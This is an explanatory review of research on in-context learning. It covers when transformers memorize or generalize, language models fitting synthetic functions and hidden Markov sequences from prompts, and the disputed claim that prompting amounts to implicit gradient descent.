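Adding tasks delays the switch to memorization because it makes the memorizing predictor more complex and reduces its advantage in training loss. The exponent magnifies the delay. In the made-up example, doubling the complexity term would move the switch from 40,000 steps to 160,000, and halving the loss advantage as well would move it to 640,000. The time to memorization should therefore grow faster than linearly with the number of tasks.

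The researchers tested this on urns, training for 2 million steps with 256 urns and for 10 million with 512. The switching time did grow faster than linearly, but in these two longest runs the switch came later than predicted. The result also depended on gradually lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. At a constant rate, the transformers moved towards memorization but levelled off before reaching it. In regression, lowering the rate helped after a warm-up of 500 steps but not after one of 5,000.

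### Generalizing as unfinished memorizing

The loss-complexity account assumes that training favours simple predictors. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, derived a similar preference in a much simpler learner, kernel regression, applied to the regression task that Raventós and colleagues had used. Kernel regression predicts the answer to a prompt from the prompt's similarity to the training prompts. Its measure of similarity is fixed in advance, so it can't develop internal circuits.

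As the number of training prompts grows, kernel regression learns the memorizing predictor starting with low-degree polynomials of the numbers in the prompt. It first learns the average training task. It then learns terms of degree three, such as $y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_{\text{query}})$, which multiplies an output, an input and the query. Adding up these terms gives the prediction after one step of gradient descent, which is a rough version of the generalizing predictor. Terms of higher degree then pull the predictions towards individual training tasks. The learner therefore generalizes before it memorizes, while it still underfits.

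The early terms depend only on the mean and covariance of the training tasks. A long random list has nearly the same mean and covariance as the normal distribution it was drawn from, so these terms also work for new tasks. Learning the individual tasks requires finer statistics. When Turnbull and Simon removed some of these finer statistics from the training tasks without changing the number of tasks, transformers took much longer to memorize. They conclude that the time to memorize depends on how closely the training tasks resemble a normal distribution, rather than on how many there are. More tasks usually mean a closer resemblance, because a longer random list better matches the distribution.

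The experiments with kernel regression used up to 50,000 prompts and closely matched the theory. The prediction that the model eventually memorizes everything comes from extending the theoretical curves to a trillion prompts.

### Does the ability to generalize last?

If generalizing is only a stage, it should always end with enough training. Raventós and colleagues saw no sign of this when the number of regression tasks in training was above their threshold. The learning curves closely resembled those of models trained on unlimited tasks. But the learning rate decreased during these runs, which may have prevented a late switch to memorizing.

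Wurgaft and colleagues say they have refuted the claim that such models only get closer to ridge regression. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the transformer approached both ridge regression and the memorizing predictor over 100,000 steps, but it approached the memorizing predictor faster. Measuring only the distance to ridge regression can therefore miss a drift towards memorization. These runs are weaker evidence about what happens above the threshold, which Raventós and colleagues put at more than 2,000 tasks for a small model. Below that threshold, their models also approached ridge regression before turning back. The two set-ups differed in noise and prompt length, so their thresholds may differ too.

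The two groups also seem to disagree about timing, but they measured different points in training. In the runs by Raventós and colleagues, the time before the model turned away from ridge regression grew more slowly than the number of tasks. They measured when the model was closest to ridge regression, while Wurgaft and colleagues measured when it had moved halfway to memorization. A model could start moving away from ridge regression fairly early and still take a very long time to reach the halfway point.

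According to the loss-complexity formula, a model trained on any finite list of tasks switches to memorizing in a finite time, because the memorizing predictor always has at least a slightly lower training loss. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that with enough tasks, this advantage could become so small that the switch never happens in practice.

Gibson and colleagues instead expect generalization to be permanent above their storage limit of about 7,000 Markov chains. The loss-complexity formula adds a penalty for each stored task but sets no maximum number of tasks, whereas a real network of fixed size must have one. It is unclear whether that maximum is low enough to matter, or whether training usually ends before the network reaches it.

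*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a simplified model of documents with different topics. When there are many topics, the generalizing solution comes first because it needs less data. The switch to memorization is then inevitable as the data grow, unless a limit on parameters or training budget prevents it. The kernel result can't show whether limited parameters have this effect, because kernel regression keeps its training prompts and gains capacity with every new one.

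An experiment could distinguish a storage limit from the loss-complexity account by training Gibson's transformer on fewer and more than 7,000 chains, without letting the learning rate fall to zero. A model can get a training loss below that of the best generalizing predictor only by memorizing, so such a loss would show that memorization had begun. If storage is the limit, the switch to memorizing should take about a hundred times as long with 6,650 chains as with 3,500, and should never happen above 7,000. The loss-complexity account predicts that the time to switch increases steeply but smoothly and keeps increasing past 7,000. A switch at 10,000 chains would rule out the proposed limit, but if no switch occurred, the run might just have been too short.

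Starting with a network that already memorizes would avoid this problem. Researchers could train a network to memorize 10,000 chains by including in its input which chain produced each sequence, as Gibson and colleagues did, then gradually remove that information and continue with ordinary training. If the network kept its lower training loss, it could have stored the chains all along, and the obstacle would be the time needed to learn them. If it returned to generalizing, or could not memorize the chains even with the extra information, that would suggest a storage limit.

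## Can language models learn the same synthetic functions and sequences?

In the experiments so far, researchers trained each model on the same kind of problem they later tested it on. Language models learn from text, without specific training in fitting lines or estimating transition matrices. Researchers can still write a synthetic problem as text in the prompt and compare the model's answer with that of the best known method.

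### Regression written as text

In *From Words to Numbers*, Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024) tested 12 language models on synthetic functions, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Each prompt listed 50 examples with labelled inputs and outputs, then gave a new set of inputs and asked for only the output. In one test, the functions were linear and only one of three inputs affected the output. Claude 3 Opus had an average error of 0.14, compared with 0.12 for linear regression. GPT-4's error was 2.26, and two standard methods based on decision trees had errors of 2.58 and 5.32.

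The functions had no noise, so linear regression should have made no error. Its error of 0.12 probably comes from rounding. The researchers rounded the inputs to two decimals, and with weights that average 50, this alone causes an error of about 0.125. Claude 3 Opus was therefore close to the best result the data allowed.

Claude 3 Opus also did well on several nonlinear functions. In a separate comparison, it beat 70 versions of the nearest-neighbour method on every dataset, so it wasn't just copying the outputs of similar examples. The language models struggled when a randomly initialized neural network generated the outputs. Garg and colleagues' transformer had handled such functions well, but it had been trained on them.

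### What a good score shows

A program drew the weights at random, so they could not have appeared in any model's training text. A good score therefore shows that the model fitted the function from the prompt, but not how it acquired that ability. Text collections contain statistics textbooks, tables of data and worked regressions, and a language model may have learned regression from these much as a synthetic model learns it from random functions. Or the ability may be a by-product of learning to predict other kinds of text. As with the synthetic models, accurate predictions also don't identify the algorithm the model uses.

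Vacareanu and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that the models had already seen the functions in training. They invented new formulas, such as a straight line with waves added to it, and Claude 3 Opus had the best average rank of all methods on these. They also told models the name of a well-known benchmark function, which might have helped them recall it, and found no significant change in accuracy. Finally, they tested Falcon 40B, whose training data is public, and found that it could do some regression, though less well than the newer models.

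The first two checks make it unlikely that the models had memorized particular formulas, but they can't rule out practice with regression in general. Researchers could test for this more directly by searching Falcon's data for tables of inputs and outputs, or by training a similar model with those tables removed. *Learning vs Retrieval* (2024), which also studies regression with language models, notes that it is hard to tell contamination from approximate retrieval of knowledge. Random functions avoid part of that problem because there are no facts about them to retrieve.

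### Functions drawn from a Gaussian process

Linear functions are very regular, so a test on less regular functions needs another way to draw them at random. One way is to use a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that doesn't require a particular formula. The function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution, and a kernel sets how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated, usually according to the distance between the inputs.

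The kernel determines how smooth the functions are. The squared exponential kernel produces very smooth curves, and the Matérn ½ kernel produces jagged ones that have no slope anywhere. With a length scale of 1, function values at inputs 0.1 apart have a correlation of 0.995 under the first kernel and 0.905 under the second. A longer length scale makes the correlation fade more slowly with distance.

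If the kernel and the noise variance $\sigma^2$ are known, so is the best prediction at a new input $x$:

$$\hat f(x) = k(x)^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y.$$

Here $K$ holds the kernel's value for every pair of examples, $k(x)$ holds its value for $x$ paired with each example, and $y$ lists the outputs. If the kernel is the product of the two inputs, the formula is ridge regression. For the three-point dataset, it again gives 5.76 at an input of 3.

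Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, drew 200 such functions from each of four kernels and showed Qwen-3 models up to 49 noisy examples of each function. The models had 8, 14 and 32 billion weights, stored at reduced precision. Their errors were generally well below those from copying the nearest example's output and close to those of the Gaussian process prediction. The 14-billion model did better than the 8-billion one, but the 32-billion model was not significantly better than the 14-billion one.

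The nearest-neighbour rule is a weak baseline here, though. Akata and colleagues report the same variance, 0.001, for the functions and for the noise, so half the variance of the nearest output is noise. Even if that example lay exactly at the query, copying its output would on average be no better than always answering zero. Beating the rule therefore requires very little learning. The learning curves are better evidence, because the models' errors fell faster for smoother functions, whose examples reveal more about the query. A constant answer would not produce that difference.

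The researchers also tested which kinds of functions the models are biased toward. For each prompt, they computed the distribution of outputs under several kernels, then checked which kernel made the model's answer most probable. With one input, the roughest kernel fit best for all three models, even when the true function was smooth. People, by contrast, tend to expect smooth functions.

This measure favours rough kernels, as Akata and colleagues acknowledge. A rough kernel leaves more uncertainty between the examples, so it gives more probability to answers far from its prediction. For example, an answer 0.5 away from the centre of a normal distribution is over 30,000 times as probable with a standard deviation of 0.5 as with one of 0.1. The measure even attributed predictions from a smooth Gaussian process to the rough kernel. After a correction for this effect, some of the language models'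 answers fitted smoother kernels better. The answers still favoured short length scales, which also make a function hard to predict. For functions of three or four inputs, even the uncorrected measure favoured the smooth kernel. The evidence for a general preference for rough functions is therefore weak.

Further training can change which kinds of functions a model's predictions favor. Akata and colleagues trained a small set of added weights in the 8-billion-parameter model on smooth functions, either by showing it correct answers or by rewarding it for small errors. Both methods brought its errors on new smooth functions closer to the Gaussian process baseline. Training on correct answers tended to make the model's predictions on rough functions less probable under the kernels tested, while training with rewards improved its predictions on both smooth and rough functions.

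### Gradient descent and two-class problems

A direct comparison with gradient descent would connect these tests to the theory of linear attention. In *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers*, Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng (2026) set out to give random linear tasks to TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion weights, and compare its error with that of one step of gradient descent and of GD++, a variant that also transforms the inputs. They report no results from this comparison, so it provides no evidence yet for or against gradient descent.

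GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash have been tested on a classification task. Each class was a cloud of points around its own centre, the two centres were exact opposites, and the model had to label a new point from a few labelled ones. When the centres were far apart, accuracy on new points was often moderate to high, but a classifier that averages the labelled points would make almost no mistakes at the sizes tested with Gemini. When the centres were close together, accuracy was often near chance, though even someone who knew both centres would be right only 62% of the time.

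### Sequences with a hidden state

In a Markov chain, the predictor is given the state at every step, whereas in a hidden Markov model it is given only a symbol. The current state produces this symbol at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. If each state always produces its own distinct symbol, the result is an ordinary Markov chain.

The best predictor keeps a belief, meaning a probability for each hidden state, and updates it after every symbol. If $a_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$, and $b_j(o)$ is the probability that state $j$ produces symbol $o$, the update is

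$$p_t(j) \;\propto\; b_j(o_t) \sum_i p_{t-1}(i)\, a_{ij}.$$

Suppose a chain has two hidden states and stays in its current state with probability 0.9. The first state produces A with probability 0.8, and the second produces B with probability 0.8. After A A A B, the last B may well be a stray symbol from the first state, so the chance that A comes next is 55%. After B B B B, the chain is almost certainly in the second state, and the chance of A is only 28%. A predictor that counts which symbol follows which would give A a 36% chance in both cases, even with unlimited data, because both sequences end in B.

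Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, tested open models from the Qwen and Llama families on sequences of up to 2,048 symbols from 234 hidden Markov models with 2 to 64 hidden states. For comparison, they gave the true probabilities to the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the most likely path through the hidden states. The language models had only a single sequence to work from, but their accuracy approached the algorithm's in many settings, and their predicted probabilities also approached the true ones.

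They also did better than methods designed for the task. One was the Baum–Welch algorithm, which alternates between estimating the hidden states and re-estimating the probabilities. It was given the correct number of states but often converged to a poor solution. Small neural networks trained for the task were less accurate and less stable.

The language models fell short when the process was very random or when the influence of the hidden chain's earlier states faded slowly. The second-largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix measures how slowly this influence fades. At 0.5, the influence of the starting state shrinks to about 0.1% after ten steps, while at 0.99, 90% of it remains. Viterbi's accuracy also dropped in the difficult settings, so part of the difficulty comes from the sequences themselves. The number of hidden states did not affect how quickly the models learned, as long as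 the randomness stayed the same.

To test whether this holds for real data, Dai and colleagues wrote out the behaviour of seven mice as sequences of stimuli, choices and rewards. With more than 1,000 trials in the prompt, a language model predicted the next choice with 86.2% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for a hidden Markov model that neuroscientists had built for this task. On a harder task, in which rats had to track changing rewards without any stimulus to guide them, longer prompts barely helped, and the language model did much worse than a specialized one.

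### Which method predicts the hidden sequences?

The 2025 paper suggested that language models might work like spectral learning, which measures how often single symbols, pairs and triples occur and uses these frequencies to update a belief without estimating the transition probabilities. But the researchers also noticed that a predictor limited to the last few symbols can come close to Viterbi when earlier states of the hidden chain quickly lose their influence on later ones. Near-optimal accuracy therefore does not prove that a model tracks the hidden state over long stretches.

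Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, studied the question in 12 open models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. They used 75 hidden Markov models with four hidden states each and prompts of up to 4,096 symbols. Their candidate algorithms included spectral learning, Baum–Welch and n-gram regression, which predicts the next symbol from the last $n$ symbols. The linear version of n-gram regression gives each of those symbols a separate contribution, while the nonlinear version has a feature for every combination of them. With four possible symbols and $n = 4$, the linear version has 16 features and the nonlinear version has 256.

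No candidate matched the language models in every setting and at every length. The researchers ruled out Baum–Welch because it did well with very little data, while the language models improved gradually. Each of the other methods came close in some settings, so the researchers looked for traces of them inside one model, Qwen-3-1.7B.

At each layer, the researchers reduced the activations to the few directions with the most variation and trained a linear probe to recover what a candidate method would have computed at that point. They then took two sequences for which the method reached different conclusions, ran the model on the first, and altered its activations using the second. They did this in three ways: swapping the whole activation vector at the last position, swapping only the part in those few directions, and making the smallest change that would alter the probe's output. If the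 model uses the information the probe recovers, its prediction should move to what the method predicts for the second sequence.

The results depended on the kind of process. In one, the hidden state changed slowly and the symbols were noisy, so a good prediction required many past symbols. In the other, the last symbol was nearly enough to identify the hidden state.

| What the researchers changed | Slow chain, noisy symbols | Fast chain, clear symbols |
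|---|---|---|
| True belief about the hidden state | changes the prediction | changes the prediction |
| Prediction from symbol pairs | almost no effect | almost as strong as the true belief |
| Spectral belief | weaker than linear n-gram | strong effect |
| Linear n-gram prediction, four symbols | strongest of the last three | strong effect |

The probe easily recovered the pair statistics for both processes, but the model's prediction did not depend on them for the slow, noisy process. The probe results alone would have wrongly suggested that the model relied on pair counts for that process.

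Dai and colleagues found two more cases of information that was present but unused. On the slow process, a probe could recover the belief from the first three layers, but swapping even the entire activation vector there didn't redirect the prediction. The swap may have had no lasting effect because later layers can still read the earlier symbols at their own positions. In OLMo-2-1B, which predicted these sequences poorly, the belief could be decoded with high accuracy, but none of the interventions worked.

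Dai and colleagues conclude that language models don't carry out optimal inference but use something like n-gram regression over a limited window, fitted by a process that resembles gradient descent. The claim about n-gram regression has good support. On the slow process, the model's predictions matched those of linear n-gram regression after 64 symbols, while those of the other methods still differed from the model's after 4,096. The claim also fits the near-optimal scores of 2025, since a short window loses little when the influence of earlier symbols fades quickly.

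The interventions provide less evidence about how the model fits its regression. A change counts as successful if it makes the model's output match the candidate's own prediction, so a candidate that already resembles the model's behaviour has an advantage. For the n-gram method, the researchers changed the scores for the next symbol, which are very nearly the answer itself. A probe could also recover the regression weights that the method would have estimated from the prompt. A stronger test of the fitting process would be to change those weights inside the model and check whether its predictions for different recent symbols changed accordingly.

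### Newer models, and reasoning before the answer

Most of these models are far behind the leading models of late 2026. The interventions used a model with 1.7 billion weights, and the largest model in the main Gaussian process tests had 32 billion. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 were among the strongest models in early 2024 but are now several generations old. Nearly all the tests also required the model to answer immediately, whereas leading models now usually write out a long chain of reasoning first. Many can also run code. A model that calls a regression program will get the right answer, but its score then doesn't measure what it can learn within a forward pass.

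Older models often did worse when they reasoned first. In one example from Vacareanu and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus was asked to explain its answer for the wavy line, and it fitted a straight line and predicted 40.69. Without an explanation it predicted 30.91, and the true value was 30.86. In another, it wrote down a regression formula whose value is above 3,600 but gave the result as about 436.6, very close to the correct 434.54. It evidently hadn't used the formula to reach that number.

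Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, found the same tendency on a larger scale. They tested 16 models on nine datasets in which a few examples follow an exact rule, including functions on lists of numbers. The models were right more often when they answered directly than when they wrote out their reasoning first, by an average of 5.1 percentage points. On the two datasets where the researchers could vary the number of examples, the gap grew as they increased it from 3 to 15.

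Part of the problem was that the models often wrote down a wrong rule, though they could still answer correctly. On the list functions, models sometimes wrote a wrong rule but still gave a correct answer that they would also have given by answering directly. This was 7.5 times as common as a correct rule leading to a right answer where direct answering would have failed. The text between the examples and the answer also lowered accuracy by itself. When the researchers had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets before answering, accuracy generally fell as the recitation got longer.

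Models trained to reason at length did not clearly avoid this problem. On three of the datasets, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8%, o1-mini 18.7% and QwQ-32B 13.5%, while four ordinary models answering directly scored between 22.5% and 28.4%. The reasoning models generated about 40 times as much text. But they all date from 2024 or early 2025, and reasoning models have improved so much since then that these scores are a poor guide to current ones. Zheng and colleagues also used exact rules, so their results don't show whether reasoning helps or hurts with noisy functions.

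*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) tested leading language models closer to the present frontier, including a Claude model, on functions of the whole numbers from 0 to 15. Every function was a bijection, meaning each output occurs exactly once. Some were also involutions, which undo themselves, so $f(3) = 9$ implies $f(9) = 3$. Each prompt listed up to seven input-output pairs, and the model then had to give a value such as $f(9)$.

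If half of the functions are involutions, the Bayesian answer is easy to calculate exactly. After $f(3) = 9$ alone, the probability that $f(9) = 3$ is roughly one half. If the prompt also shows $f(7) = 2$ and $f(2) = 7$, an involution becomes much more likely, and the probability rises above 90%. The language models' predictions changed in the right direction, growing more certain with more pairs and shifting towards the correct type of function.

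The language models were still further from the exact answer than a small transformer trained on this problem. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* warns that the comparison is uneven, partly because the researchers could only estimate the language models' probabilities from limited outputs or repeated samples. The small transformer had also learned from its training data how common involutions were. The language models' prompts specified only that $f$ was a bijection, so a model that assumed involutions were rare would miss the benchmark's answer even if it reasoned correctly.

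## Do language models learn from text examples by gradient descent?

A small linear attention layer trained on regression prompts learns to take a gradient descent step on the examples it is given. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) claimed in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* that GPT models trained on ordinary text do something similar. (This is a different Dai from the one who studied hidden Markov models.) They argued that attention computes an update from the labelled examples in a prompt and applies it without changing the stored weights, so the prompt has much the same effect as a short round of fine-tuning on those examples.

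### Attention rewritten as a weight update

The argument starts from the match between gradient descent and linear attention. When gradient descent updates a linear layer, the update affects a new input just as linear attention would, with the training inputs as keys and the error signals as values. Dai and colleagues ran this identity backwards. They dropped the softmax from an attention head and split its output into a part from the query's own text and a part from the examples:

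$$W_{\text{zero}}\,q + \sum_i (W_V x'_i)(W_K x'_i)^\top q = (W_{\text{zero}} + \Delta W)\,q.$$

Here $x'_i$ is the vector for the $i$-th token of the examples, $W_{\text{zero}}$ gives the head's output when the prompt has no examples, and $\Delta W$ is what the examples add to $W_{\text{zero}}$. Dai and colleagues call the vectors $W_V x'_i$ "meta-gradients" because they take the place of the error signals.

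In gradient descent, though, the error signals come from a loss, while $W_V x'_i$ is whatever the head's value matrix produces. The correct weight for the three-point dataset is 2. A head whose values are a tenth of the outputs produces an update of 1.2, which is a real gradient step. A head with the signs of those values reversed produces an update of −1.2, which makes the fit worse but still counts as a weight update in the algebra. Since the identity holds for every head of linear attention, the case for implicit fine-tuning depends on experiments.

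### How similar are prompting and fine-tuning?

Dai and colleagues compared in-context learning with fine-tuning in GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, using six datasets for classifying short texts, mostly by sentiment. Prompts held up to 32 examples. They fine-tuned the models on the same examples in the same order, taking one gradient step per example and updating only the key and value matrices.

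| What the researchers compared | 1.3 billion | 2.7 billion | For reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fine-tuning's new correct answers that prompting also got right | 85.6% | 89.4% | none given |
| Changes in attention outputs (cosine) | 0.186 | 0.225 | about 0 for random changes |
| Attention scores within the query (cosine) | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before fine-tuning |
| Ranking of the example tokens by attention (rank correlation) | 0.193 | 0.214 | about 0 for random weights |

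The first row is less impressive than it looks, because prompting was right so often that it was bound to share many of fine-tuning's successes. On SST2, a set of film-review sentences, the two methods clearly had very different effects on the smaller model. Its accuracy was 70.5% without examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with examples in the prompt.

The other similarities are above chance but low. A cosine of 0.186 is an angle of about 79 degrees, compared with 90 for unrelated directions. Blaine, who runs the interest group AI Safety Tokyo, raised a further problem in the Alignment Forum post *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*. Prompting and fine-tuning both improve a model, while random changes usually make it worse, so the changes from prompting and fine-tuning may resemble each other more than they resemble random changes, whatever mechanism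 produces them.

Dai and colleagues also used the analogy to modify attention. Momentum speeds up gradient descent by averaging recent gradients, so they added a running average of recent values to the attention in a model with 350 million weights. Its average accuracy on six in-context tasks rose from 51.9% to 54.7%. They take this as support for their account, but note that the change also makes attention favour recent tokens, which was already known to help language models.

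### Untrained models score about as well

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison with the 1.3-billion-weight model and found a flaw in the measure of attention outputs. Dai and colleagues had rescaled each output vector to length one before calculating its change. If a change makes the vector longer, rescaling shrinks the original part of it, so the measured change points partly in the opposite direction to the original vector. Two unrelated changes share this component, which makes them look similar. Deutch and colleagues calculate that two random changes, each about 1.7 times as long as the original vector, would get a similarity of 0.25, more than either model's average in the table. Without the rescaling, the model's average similarity fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

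Deutch and colleagues then applied the corrected measure to a model with random weights. Such a model can't learn in context, so any similarity to gradient descent must come from the architecture or the measure itself. For attention outputs, the trained and untrained models both averaged about 0.09 over five datasets. For changes in attention scores, the trained model averaged 0.22 and the untrained one 0.15, although the untrained model scored slightly higher on two of the five datasets. They conclude that untrained models score at least as well as trained ones, but this is true only for attention outputs.

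In-context learning also differs from fine-tuning because it happens in a forward pass, where each layer's computation depends only on the layers below it, while the gradient for a layer in fine-tuning also depends on the layers above. Deutch and colleagues therefore tried a version of gradient descent that updates each layer without using later layers. It turns the layer's output directly into a prediction of the next token and updates the layer to reduce the prediction's error. The similarity to in-context learning rose from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for changes in attention scores. These numbers are still low, and the layer-by-layer version also makes larger updates, which may account for some of the increase.

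### What weights can do and what training produces

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that, for a given task, some transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent. The second is that the equivalence holds for any well-defined task and any weights produced by ordinary pretraining. The linear-attention construction proves the first claim. Von Oswald and colleagues also showed that training can find such weights, but Shen and colleagues object that this training used only regression prompts, not ordinary text.

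Shen and colleagues also argue that the constructed weights are very different from those of real models. In a construction the size of LLaMA-7B, an open language model with 7 billion weights, more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would be zero, as would about 75% of those in the value matrix. LLaMA's actual matrices have far fewer entries close to zero.

This rules out a literal copy of the construction, but a model could still run the same algorithm. The construction's matrices are mostly zeros because it keeps inputs and outputs in separate slots of each vector. If a model stored them along other directions of the residual stream, the same computation would need matrices with few zeros. Shen and colleagues also object that the construction's step size depends on the number of examples, whereas a model's weights are fixed before it receives the prompt. The trained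 linear layers, however, learned one step size that suited their training prompts.

Their last objection to the construction is that the weights of GPT-J, another open model, kept changing between 310,000 and 380,000 training steps while its in-context accuracy barely changed. A proof about one exact setting of the weights therefore isn't enough to explain in-context learning, although many settings could run the same algorithm.

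### Does the order of the examples matter?

If in-context learning is equivalent to some algorithm, reordering the examples must affect both equally. Standard gradient descent averages the gradient over all the examples, so their order makes no difference. Language models' answers do depend on the order, so Shen and colleagues conclude that in-context learning can't be equivalent to standard gradient descent.

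Deutch and colleagues reply that gradient descent can also take the examples one at a time, as it did in Dai's experiments. Suppose a linear function has two inputs, and the examples are (1, 0) and (1, 1), both with output 1. If the weights start at zero and the step size is 0.5, one pass in that order gives the weights (0.75, 0.25). The reverse order gives (0.75, 0.5).

Shen and colleagues tested variants of this kind. They prompted LLaMA-7B with eight labeled news stories in ten different orders and measured how much its output probabilities for the topics varied. They then fine-tuned it on the same ten orders with stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model on a few examples at a time, and with Adam, a variant that adapts its step sizes. The probabilities varied considerably more when the examples were in the prompt than when the model was fine-tuned on them. The same was true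 with other batch sizes and in GPT-J and Qwen-7B.

However, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned on the eight examples for up to 200 passes and measured the result only after every 20. Repeated passes can remove the effect of order. In the two-example problem, further passes in either order bring the weights to (1, 0), the only values that fit both examples. Shen and colleagues also saw sensitivity to order shrink as fine-tuning continued. Their result is evidence against sequential descent over many passes, but not against the single pass that Dai and colleagues had proposed.

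A transformer that ran gradient descent internally could also be sensitive to the order of its examples, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The activations for the first example therefore can't reflect later ones. With several layers, the corrections to early examples would rest on less data than those to late ones.

### LLaMA's answers compared with fine-tuning

Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B one to eight examples in its prompt from each of four datasets: news topics (AGNews), film-review sentiment (SST-2), and two that ask whether one statement follows from another (CB and RTE). They also fine-tuned copies of the model on the same examples at four learning rates. They then compared the prompted and fine-tuned models' accuracy, their ten most probable next tokens, and the probabilities of the tokens that appeared in both top-ten lists.

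In-context learning and fine-tuning differed on all three measures. Reordering the examples in the prompt changed the model's top tokens less than replacing prompting with fine-tuning did. With a single example, at least one fine-tuned copy came close to the in-context accuracy on each dataset, but the learning rate that achieved this varied. In-context accuracy rose faster than fine-tuned accuracy with more examples. On AGNews, models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights showed a similar gap.

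Fine-tuning needed far more data to do well:

| Dataset | Accuracy after fine-tuning on 8 examples | On 512 examples |
|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 42% | 69% |
| CB | 39% | 72% |
| SST-2 | 49% | 75% |
| RTE | 36% | 65% |

With 512 examples, the accuracies were comparable to those from prompting with a few examples. CB has only 250 training examples, so its 512 presumably include repeats or items from other parts of the dataset. RTE has two labels, so 36% is worse than guessing. An answer counted as wrong if any other token in the vocabulary was more probable than the right label, so part of the shortfall may come from models that failed to produce a label at all.

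Shen and colleagues suggest that the model uses the examples to identify the task and then relies on what it learned about that task in earlier training. That would explain why so few examples are enough. The low overlap in top tokens is weaker evidence against gradient descent than it seems, because the same study also found little overlap between most pairs of fine-tuned copies that differed in learning rate or stage of training.

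Fine-tuning all 7 billion weights is also a poor proxy for what the synthetic models do, because the function they fit has only a few weights. Deutch and colleagues point out that the two lines of research mean quite different things by "gradient descent". In Dai's version it updates the language model itself, while in von Oswald's it updates a small linear model that the transformer fits to the examples, so evidence against one version has little bearing on the other.

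Shen and colleagues tried to test the second possibility by fine-tuning only the value matrix of one layer, either near the middle of LLaMA or near its end, but the gaps remained. They acknowledge that they could not search every subset of the weights for an internal model. The internal model also need not be a subset of the weights, since in the linear-attention construction the fitted weight vector is only implicit in the activations. A closer test would freeze the language model, fit a small linear readout to its activations on the examples with one or a few gradient steps, and check whether the readout made the same mistakes as the model does in context.

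Shen and colleagues describe the equivalence as "an open hypothesis". They concede that claiming it for all tasks may be too strong, and that it may hold only for certain tasks or numbers of examples.

### Context as an exact change of weights

The algebra of Dai and colleagues works only without the softmax. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, found a way to rewrite context as a weight change that is exact for any kind of attention. They put the change in the feed-forward network that follows the attention layer and begins by multiplying its input by a matrix $W$. Let $a$ be the attention output at the query when the prompt has no context, and $a_C$ the output when it does. In the simplest case, without residual connections, removing the context and adding the following matrix to $W$ leaves the network's output unchanged:

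$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a_C - a)\,a^\top}{\lVert a \rVert^2}.$$

This works because $\Delta W\,a = W(a_C - a)$, which is the change the context makes to the product. For example, let $W = (3, 1)$, $a = (1, 0)$ and $a_C = (1, 2)$. The product is 3 without the context and 5 with it. The formula gives $\Delta W = (2, 0)$, and multiplying $a$ by the new weights $(5, 1)$ also gives 5.

The matrix $\Delta W$ has rank one, meaning it is the product of a column and a row. It is the smallest change that has this effect. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to every position and layer of a more realistic transformer, where a bias also has to change. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) does the same for architectures like those of Llama and Gemma, two families of open language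 models.

The weight change depends on the query, so it has to be recalculated for every token the model generates, whereas fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all queries. Dherin and colleagues therefore looked for a single change that would work for many queries, in a one-layer transformer trained on linear functions. They fitted this change to the separate changes for up to 100 queries. With enough queries, it nearly reproduced the context's effect on new queries.

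### A gradient of what?

Blaine's main objection to Dai and colleagues was that gradient descent reduces some loss, and they had not identified one. Blaine asked, "Of what function is the meta-gradient a gradient?" Blaine also noted that Dai and colleagues had deliberately matched most of the properties they listed as common to prompting and fine-tuning, such as the order of the examples and the restriction to keys and values.

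In the exact rewriting by Dherin and colleagues, adding context tokens one at a time produces a sequence of weight matrices, and they show that each change in the sequence has the form of a gradient step. But any sequence can be written that way. If a number goes from 3 to 7 and then to 2, the first change is a gradient step of size 1 on the loss $-4w$, and the second is a step of the same size on the loss $5w$. Each loss was chosen afterwards to match the change, so we can't tell from the losses whether the sequence is approaching any particular value.

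Dherin and colleagues call the gradient form an algebraic consequence of adding up the changes, and they point out that it holds for any prompt and any weights, even those of an untrained model. Innocenti and Achour's general formula requires only two vectors, the feed-forward network's inputs with and without the context. To show that a model optimizes something, researchers would have to name a loss in advance, such as the error on the examples in the prompt, and show that the model's computation reduces it.

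Dherin and colleagues found that, in a transformer trained on linear functions, the implicit weight changes pointed in much the same direction as the updates from fine-tuning on the same examples, and both reduced the test error in similar ways. But this was a synthetic model, and other experiments had already found behaviour close to gradient descent in such models. Innocenti and Achour suggest studying models trained on language next.

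Some people who replied to Blaine's post suggested other ways a language model might improve its predictions step by step. One suggestion drew on predictive coding, a theory in which a system compares its predictions with its input and uses the errors to correct itself. A language model might predict each token of the prompt internally, compare the prediction with the actual token, and use attention to pass the error on to later examples. This would at least specify what the model was minimizing. Blaine liked the idea but knew of no evidence that GPT works this way, and considered it as unproven as learning by gradient descent.

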